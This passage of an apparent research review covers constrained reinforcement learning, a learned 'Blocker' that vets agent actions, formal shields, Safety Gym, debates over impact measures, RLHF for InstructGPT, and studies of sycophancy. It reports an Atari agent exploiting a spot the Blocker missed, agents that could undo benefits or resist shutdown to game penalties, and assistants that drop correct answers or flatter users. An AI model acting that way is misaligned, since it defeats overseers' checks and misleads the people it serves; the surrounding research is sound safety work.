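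### A fine that rises and falls

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy, treating λ as a fine for each unit of cost, and then it updates the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

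The fine goes up when the average cost is above d and goes down when it is below d, though never below zero. The step size η controls how quickly the fine changes.

In an invented example, d = 25, η = 0.01 and the fine starts at 0. The algorithm measures the average cost per episode over a batch, then updates the fine.

| Batch | Fine during the batch | Average cost | Cost above the limit | Fine afterwards |
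|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 55 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 35 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 20 | −5 | 0.85 |

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through a danger area, which earns it 0.6 more reward and adds 1 to the cost. In the first batch there is no penalty, so the shortcut is worth 0.6. In the second, the penalty reduces that to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the robot still gains by taking it. The robot first has a reason to go around in the third batch, when the shortcut is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. By the fourth batch the policy is within the limit, but the average cost over all four batches is about 46, nearly twice the limit, and most of the excess comes from the first two. The method can't avoid this excess because it raises the penalty only in response to costs already incurred.

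The problem can also return. If the cost stays at 20, the fine drops by 0.05 per batch, and after six more batches it is 0.55. The shortcut is then worth taking again, and the cost climbs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that such oscillations and overshoots lead agents to violate their constraints during training. They compared the multiplier to an engineering controller that responds only to the accumulated sum of past errors, which makes it slow to start correcting and slow to stop. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum grows especially fast if the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. Stooke and his colleagues added a term that depends on the present excess and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing, so the fine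 can go up while the cost is still rising towards the limit. This made learning steadier, but the agent still has to incur some cost before it can learn which actions to avoid.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the agent within its cost limit, d, at every update. CPO makes only small changes to the policy. Within that range, it looks for the change that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost below d, and it recalculates the penalty at each update instead of accumulating it. The paper proved that an idealised version of each update improves the reward and satisfies the constraints. The neural-network version only approximates this, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warned that the approximations sometimes produce bad updates.

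### An overseer who blocks actions

Saunders and colleagues wanted to avoid all catastrophes, even during training. They defined a catastrophic action as one the human overseer would never accept, even at the start of training. For example, a learner driver can be allowed to drive too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a person reviews each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If action a in state s looks catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe action a\*, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its reward. The system records every pair (s, a) and whether the person blocked it. Once there are enough examples, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. Its threshold for blocking is set low to reduce the chance of missing a catastrophic action, even though this means blocking some harmless ones.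 The Blocker then replaces the person and oversees the agent permanently.

The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games, with two of them acting as overseers. In Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it wasn't allowed to lose a life on the first level. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Many real accidents are harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake comes long before the damage.

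The overseers watched for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized very heavily for catastrophes but not blocked after the initial period. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the explanation seems to be *catastrophic forgetting*, where a neural network loses things it learned earlier as it continues to learn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic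 actions when the researchers turned off learning and made it always take its most probable action. An agent that continues to learn may therefore need a Blocker long after it first learns to avoid catastrophes.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The first Road Runner Blocker was much less reliable. In that game, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably not learned to recognise the danger there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per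 frame. Reward had kept pushing the agent towards whatever the Blocker failed to catch, without any intent to deceive on the agent's part.

The main obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But an agent that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days. Safer agents thus make the overseer's training data more expensive. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year of watching.

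Researchers suggested calling a person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar, or using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator. Robotics researchers still train real robots by having people take control of them at times. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), which proposes training an agent to intervene instead, most such systems still depend on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction.

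### Shields built from a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human overseer with a provably correct program called a *shield*. The shield allows or blocks actions according to written safety rules and a rough model of the environment. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

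One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy on heating. It has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The model contains only what the engineers already know: the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to reduce wear.

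To build the shield, an algorithm combines the rules and the model into a game between the controller and the environment, here with 602 states. It assumes that the environment will make the worst move the model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can still keep every rule forever. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another such state. It therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. For the same reason, it forbids closing the valve when the tank is nearly empty.

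A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. Like the Blocker, a shield makes the combined system safe but doesn't guarantee that the agent's own policy is safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two gridworlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents broke no rules during training. In the driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding didn't reduce performance in any test, and in most tests the shielded agents learned faster, partly because they didn't spend time on actions that ended in a crash.

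The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the tank might overflow even with the shield working as designed. The test conditions were favourable, because the gridworld shields had precise models and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and depth from the game's internal state, while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues considered some model necessary, since without one there is no way to know which actions are safe in which situation. Saunders and colleagues got that knowledge from a person instead. This suits dangers that people recognise easily but can't write down, though it doesn't prove that the Blocker has learned to recognise them.

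### Safety Gym

By 2019, researchers were testing their methods in different environments and measuring safety in different ways, so the methods were hard to compare. Amodei, who had co-written the 2016 list of problems, worked with Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam at OpenAI on a common test called Safety Gym. They released it in November 2019 and proposed constrained RL as the standard way to formulate safe exploration.

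Safety Gym is a set of simulated rooms in which a robot moves among obstacles. The three robots are Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each has to reach a series of goal areas, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the room, it counts as a safety violation if the robot enters a marked danger area, presses a wrong button, or touches a fragile vase, a pillar or a moving object. The objects start each episode in new positions, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. The suite has 18 such environments at two levels of difficulty, and 9 without hazards for checking that an algorithm can learn the task.

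In the experiments, each time step with an unsafe contact added a cost of 1, and every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at d = 25 per episode. Besides the reward and cost of the final policy, they measured the *cost rate*, the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. An agent that averaged exactly 25 per episode throughout training would have a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. The hypothetical agent in the Lagrangian example would have a cost rate of about 0.046, even though its final policy was within the limit.

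The cost rate counts every unsafe step the agent takes while learning, which the final policy's score leaves out. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a very long run can average away a dangerous start, and that a run that swings between safe and unsafe can score the same as a steady one. The target cost rate of 0.025 was also far from the "no catastrophes" standard of Saunders and colleagues. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so it allowed 250,000 unsafe steps. That is acceptable when a simulated robot bumps into vases, but not when a real one trains among people.

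Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, two standard RL algorithms, were trained on reward alone. The Lagrangian versions of both added an adjustable penalty for unsafe behavior. CPO, the 2017 algorithm, is designed to stay within the limit at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1 on each measure.

| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
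|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. CPO earned much more reward but remained well above the limit, which Ray and colleagues attributed to its approximations. This reversed the 2017 CPO paper's finding, and is more convincing because Achiam co-wrote both papers. However, Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand, used three random seeds per environment, and left out a learned failure predictor used in the earlier CPO experiments.

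The averages combine very different results for different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward with the simple Point robot but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Standard RL could teach Doggo to walk, and constrained RL could teach simpler robots to avoid obstacles, but none of the constrained methods taught Doggo to do its tasks within the limit. Ray and colleagues thought model-free algorithms that don't store past experience faced a basic barrier, because they must keep having accidents to keep learning from them.

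OpenAI's announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs in safe exploration, but the company later stopped maintaining Safety Gym. The repository's description, as copied by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, labels it an archive with no updates expected, and it was last changed in April 2023. By then it was already hard to use. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) criticised the accompanying algorithms for relying on an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. According to Ji and colleagues, the program that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator had been unsupported since 2021.

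Researchers elsewhere continued to use the benchmark and rebuilt it. The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL. Ji and colleagues at Peking University kept the benchmark's three robots in Safety-Gymnasium and added more robots and tasks, and *GUARD* (2023) also built on the original. The cost rate was less widely adopted. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) noted that many benchmark comparisons in safe RL use only the reward and cost of the final policy, so they don't measure how safely the agent explored.

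## Why researchers left impact measures, 2019 to 2022

By 2022, two of the most active researchers on impact measures, Alex Turner and Victoria Krakovna, had turned to other topics, though work on safe exploration continued elsewhere. Doubts about impact measures were older. In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but said he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of *alignment*, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. Turner then started a public online discussion in which he listed his own reasons for pessimism and asked other researchers for theirs. Some participants doubted that an impact measure could work outside a toy world, and others doubted that a working one would be of much use.

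### Air molecules

Krakovna's main concern in 2019 was that an impact measure with no information about human values would respond mostly to heat, air currents and the positions of molecules. A gridworld contains only what its designer put there, but a real room also contains air, which a robot disturbs as it crosses the room. With random auxiliary functions, the AUP penalty would depend mostly on how the air molecules were arranged, and breaking a vase would hardly change it.

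An invented example shows why adjusting the penalty weight, λ, may not help. Suppose the measure counts every feature of the room that differs from how it would have been if the robot had stood still. Going around the vase changes 500 features of the air. Going through it changes the same 500, plus the vase. The robot earns 0.9 for going around and 1 for going through. It prefers going around to going through only if

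0.9 − 500λ > 1 − 501λ, which means λ > 0.1

but it prefers going around to standing still only if

0.9 − 500λ > 0, which means λ < 0.0018

No weight satisfies both conditions. With a very low weight the robot breaks the vase, and with any higher one it never sets off.

A designer could stop the agent from perceiving air molecules, so that all their arrangements look the same to it. But Krakovna pointed out that some things people care about, such as poisonous gas, are also hard to perceive. Turner asked about an agent whose only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her objection didn't apply to that function, because it isn't random. But someone has to choose such a function. Turner's team later got good results in SafeLife with a single auxiliary function, but a SafeLife board contains nothing comparable to air, so the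 experiment didn't test her objection.

### Butterfly effects

Daniel Filan, another participant, argued that any computer doing important work will change the world a great deal. Its heat disturbs the atmosphere and eventually alters the weather. People then do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. If all these changes count as impact, no action has a low impact.

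Krakovna thought people avoid the problem by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Someone who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car is responsible for the accident, while someone hit by a falling brick isn't. But an AI system might predict much more than people can, so it could cause butterfly effects on purpose if they carried no penalty. Filan returned to this when he interviewed Krakovna for the podcast AXRP (2021), suggesting that a butterfly that changes next year's weather by flapping its wings probably shouldn't count as causing a side effect, but an agent that steers a hurricane into a major city should.

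Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that better prediction gives an agent a stronger incentive to do nothing under an impact penalty. An agent with a powerful physics model foresees more of each action's chaotic effects. If designers weaken its predictions, it will also miss the side effects that people care about. A coarser description of the world doesn't remove the chaos either, since it would still show changes in the weather. The objection is most serious where the environment is sensitive to actions that an agent needs for most tasks, such as moving. It matters less if only firing a weapon has chaotic effects, since a penalty that discourages firing does little harm.

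Lindner and colleagues also considered Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 suggestion to compare probabilities instead of two particular futures. The penalty would depend on the difference between p(sₜ | A) and p(sₜ | B), the probabilities of each state at time t under the agent's course of action A and the baseline's B. Both probabilities average over all the disturbances that the agent didn't cause. Taking a different route to work barely changes the probability of a hurricane next year, while steering a hurricane towards a city makes it nearly certain that one will hit. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea.

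Averaging helps with the weather, but it can give the wrong answer in other cases. Krakovna gave AXRP the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent shouldn't take the sushi away if the person was going to come, and it shouldn't destroy the sushi if they weren't. She therefore wanted to compare the agent's behaviour with one specific course of events. In a simulation she could do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, but she didn't know how to do it in the real world.

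Krakovna replied to the butterfly objection that an agent can preserve options even if it can't preserve states. In a chaotic world, acting and not acting lead to entirely different states. But breaking a vase still makes it harder to satisfy an auxiliary function that rewards intact vases, however the weather changes. She expected chaos to stop being a problem once designers had a good set of auxiliary functions. Her reply is reasonable, but it depends on first solving the problem of the air molecules.

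### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had argued that it is hard to satisfy three requirements at once: objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety (preventing every catastrophe) and usefulness (leaving the agent able to do its job). He thought researchers were aiming for objectivity and safety, and hadn't yet dealt with how little an agent with both might be able to do.

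By 2021, Krakovna largely agreed. She told the AXRP podcast that an impact measure probably couldn't be useful without some information about human values. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and a measure can't distinguish that case from the ordinary one without information about what people want from the water.

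Lindner and colleagues gave a more practical example. An AI agent runs a chemical plant that can make its product through several different reactions. It is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It will favour a reaction with little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction releases only harmless gases such as oxygen. A higher penalty weight makes the agent shut the plant down, and a lower one doesn't make it choose the harmless reaction. The penalty might also discourage improvements, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. AUP can distinguish good effects from bad ones if designers choose suitable auxiliary functions. But those functions would have to be right in every situation the agent might meet, and designers had turned to impact measures because they couldn't write a reward function that met that standard.

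These examples count heavily against objectivity, but less against the more modest aim of preventing only catastrophes, which Wei Dai, another participant, took to be the aim of AUP. He objected that such a system might still do serious damage short of a catastrophe. People therefore couldn't safely give it ordinary work, such as inventing a better product, and would have to reserve it for tasks important enough to justify the risk.

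Abram Demski worried that an agent with a slightly wrong penalty would still look for the highest score, and so would tend to find whatever harm the penalty didn't cover. The Road Runner agent had done much the same when it found a place to die that the Blocker hadn't learned to recognise. Demski preferred *mild optimisation*, building agents that don't pursue their objective to the limit. He admitted that a mild optimiser might cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but he thought negligence was the easier problem to solve.

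Other objections would apply even to a perfect measure. Turner listed competition as one, since safety measures take time and computing power, and the first developer to weaken the penalty too far, or drop it, could cause the disaster everyone else had avoided. Paul Christiano expected change in the world to accelerate until people could no longer follow it and needed AI systems to help them negotiate agreements, manage new technologies and improve institutions. It isn't clear what "low impact" would mean for a system with that job, since the work is meant to change a lot. Gridworld experiments could not have answered either objection, and I expect both objections mattered more to people choosing a research topic than the details of any formula.

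### Learning values directly

Filan also thought that a workable measure would have to describe the world much as people do when they judge outcomes. Teaching an AI system to do this might take about as much human input as teaching it people's values, in which case researchers could teach it the values instead and would not need an impact measure. He called this an impression, not a firm belief.

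Krakovna replied that an impact measure doesn't have to be free of human values, as long as it is easier to design than a complete account of them. She pointed to a method that Shah, the critic of objective measures, had developed with colleagues. It infers what people care about from the state of the environment before the agent acts. People have already arranged the places they live in, so an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests they have been careful to walk around it. The method needs no further human input, but it probably reveals little about things people have never had to protect.

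Her reply in 2021 was more modest. She told AXRP that a separate low-impact term might make a reward function easier for people to inspect, though she wasn't very certain. That would be a reason to keep what the system has learned about people's values in two parts. But the system would still have to learn just as much, so most of Filan's objection still holds.

### Impact as a way to clarify concepts

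While he was still working on AUP, about two years before he finished his PhD, Turner wrote that he broadly agreed with the doubts about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He was excited instead by "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, work on AUP led him to ask why so many different goals give an agent a reason to gain power, and he proved theorems about when this happens.

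*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* similarly argued that impact measures were unlikely to do much for *outer alignment* (giving a system the right objective) or *inner alignment* (making sure the trained system pursues that objective), but that a better understanding of impact could be extremely helpful elsewhere. It proposed splitting a model into an objective and a procedure for pursuing objectives, so that people could check that the objective was acceptable and, separately, that the procedure didn't favour some values over others.

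Turner's theorems show that research on impact did clarify some concepts. This is a fairly weak defence of impact measures, because research on many other topics does the same.

### Design problems that remained in 2021

Researchers who wanted a working impact measure had to choose a baseline, a way of simulating delayed effects and a penalty weight. Lindner and colleagues found unsolved problems with all three.

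The inaction and stepwise baselines can both lead to a crash if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. An expert could write a safe policy to use instead, but that takes time and isn't always possible.

Offsetting was a harder problem. Filan asked Krakovna about an AI system that invents a cure for cancer. Patients who would have died live longer and do things they wouldn't otherwise have done, all of which differs from a baseline in which nobody invented the cure. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by undoing the benefits after collecting its reward. Krakovna had suggested that the reward function cover the outcomes people want to keep, but she agreed that nobody could easily list all the good consequences of a cure. Another option was to reset the baseline when the agent finishes its task. She said on AXRP that this felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer.

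Lindner and colleagues had further objections to rewarding the agent for every state in which its task is complete, as Krakovna's 2020 paper had proposed. The reward might be large enough to make the agent accept other harms that come with those states. Many tasks also have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

They suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would have to leave the consequences of its goal alone but could undo everything else. In the conveyor-belt example, the vase is intact because the agent achieved its goal, so the agent mustn't put it back on the belt. In the shopping example, the open door is only a step on the way to the shop, so the agent may close it. This approach requires a causal graph and a definite goal, and they left open how to extend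 it to other tasks.

Delayed effects caused another problem. In AUP's simulations the agent does nothing after its first action, so a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing, and a safe jump is penalized as if it were a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggested simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Designers often start with a high penalty weight λ and lower it until the agent begins to do its task. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the useful range of λ can be very small. If the agent does nothing above 0.48 and causes harm below 0.42, a designer who lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.1 will see no activity at 0.5 and then try 0.4, which is already unsafe.

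Despite all this, Lindner and colleagues called impact measures a promising idea. They suggested, for example, treating a large penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designer for feedback. The measure would then help people decide when to supervise the agent, and wouldn't have to identify bad effects on its own.

### Turner and Krakovna move on

In 2019, Krakovna thought the most informative test of impact measures would be to try them beyond gridworlds, for example in Atari games. Turner's team took a step in that direction with SafeLife in 2020 and got good results. A failed experiment is therefore unlikely to explain why both researchers had left the topic by 2022.

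In 2022, Turner looked back on his PhD and called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. He was still pleased that an agent could become cautious in complicated environments just by preserving its ability to pursue one random objective, but he wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He thought he had stayed with them because they were familiar, had clear boundaries and let him prove theorems, which he enjoyed.

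Turner had recently become more hopeful about alignment because of new ideas about how people form their values. He had also become more pessimistic about several older approaches, including AUP, although the new ideas gave him no specific objections to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to the older approaches because he had nothing better to hope for. His change of mind is therefore poor evidence that he had found a new flaw in AUP. It fits better with the doubts he had held for years about its usefulness.

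Krakovna agreed in her reply that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and said she had moved on as well. She disagreed with Turner about power-seeking. She thought his theorems might help people build systems that don't seek power, and she had often used his paper to explain the danger to machine-learning researchers. Neither gave the rise of language models as a reason for leaving. Turner made that connection only in October 2024, when he wrote that AI had taken a different path from the one he had imagined.

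### The authors of InstructGPT

Some researchers who had worked on accident problems later worked on language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained using people's comparisons of its answers. Five of the paper's 20 authors had helped write the 2016 list of problems or build one of the main test environments.

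| Earlier work | Authors also on the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016 | Paul Christiano, John Schulman |
| AI Safety Gridworlds, 2017 | Jan Leike |
| SafeLife, 2019 | Carroll Wainwright |
| Safety Gym, 2019 | Alex Ray |
| Relative reachability, 2018 | none |
| Attainable utility preservation, 2019 | none |
| Future tasks, 2020 | none |

The paper lists Christiano, Leike and Wainwright among its primary authors, and Leike was one of the two team leaders. So people who knew the older problems well helped make human feedback a central method for language models.

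Some of these researchers worked on both topics rather than giving up one for the other. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues published a paper on learning from human preferences in 2017, the same year as AI Safety Gridworlds, so Leike was working on both at once. Amodei co-wrote the Safety Gym paper two years later. An author list also doesn't show how people divided their time or what they did next. Christiano, for example, had already left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center when the InstructGPT paper came out.

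Five names also can't show that a field shrank. Several of these people already worked at the company that produced InstructGPT, so some overlap was likely. Joshua Achiam, who also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, isn't listed as an author on InstructGPT and published further work on constrained RL in 2020. New researchers, such as the group at Peking University that rebuilt Safety Gym, can replace those who leave. Measuring a decline would require following everyone who published on the two topics and counting the newcomers.

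The table shows that none of the researchers who proposed the three main impact measures worked on InstructGPT, so that project didn't draw them away from side-effect research. The InstructGPT paper uses "side-effects" in a different sense: efforts to make a language model less toxic can also make it worse at modelling text from under-represented groups.

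## The language-model problems that grew after 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Ouyang and colleagues called that objective misaligned because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. To correct the misalignment, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Researchers had first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017.

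### How RLHF works

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Some of the roughly 13,000 prompts came from the contractors and others from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. This stage is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and it produces the starting model for the later stages.

Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one ranking provides a lot of data. OpenAI used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the training minimises

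loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers y₁. If the scores are 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model has them the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

In the last stage, OpenAI trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

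r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is β · log 10, or about 2.3β. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement. A model that drifts too far from its starting point can find answers that score well and aren't good. (OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, since RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard language tests.)

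This objective has nearly the same form as an impact measure, which takes a reward and subtracts a weight times the distance from a baseline. It also resembles the 2016 suggestion to start from a policy known to be safe and improve on it. But the distance here is between probabilities of text. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. If the SFT model was just as likely to say so, the penalty is zero, even if the person is poisoned. If the chatbot starts saying "Hi" where the SFT model said "Hello", it incurs a penalty even though the change makes no difference to anyone.

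Exploration is also much less dangerous here than on a factory floor. The model explores by sampling answers and learning from their scores. During this stage the answers go to the reward model and nobody acts on them, so a terrible answer only gets a low score.

The method worked well by its own standard, which was the approval of a particular group of contractors. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

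### Sycophancy

Training a model to win people's approval might teach it to tell them what they want to hear. Ajeya Cotra raised this possibility in a 2021 blog post, and in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests that models tended to repeat the political and philosophical views users said they held. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the same tendency in ordinary written answers from five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

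"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested AI assistants on four tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on the same argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. They gave up correct answers when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

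Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. More truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

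The most quoted result in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" is that the reward model for Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. The test used 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and the sycophantic answers agreed with the user. The comparison favored those answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more of their feedback might not fix the problem.

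Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes this worse. They started from a known result about the RLHF objective. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is

π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer thus becomes more or less likely according to its score, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger. It follows that agreement with a false belief increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

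In an invented example, the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0. Agreement rises to 64% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 0.5. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises that to 2.7%, so a model that already gives the correct answer a high probability has little sycophancy to amplify. Real scores vary between answers. Shapira and colleagues showed that a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can make strong optimisation increase sycophancy even where mild optimisation would reduce it. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

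This explains how RLHF can amplify sycophancy, but most of the sycophancy may already be present before RLHF begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in percent. The factual test measures how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, the opinion test how often it sides with the user, and the social test how often it flatters someone who asks for advice or avoids challenging them.

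| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
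| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

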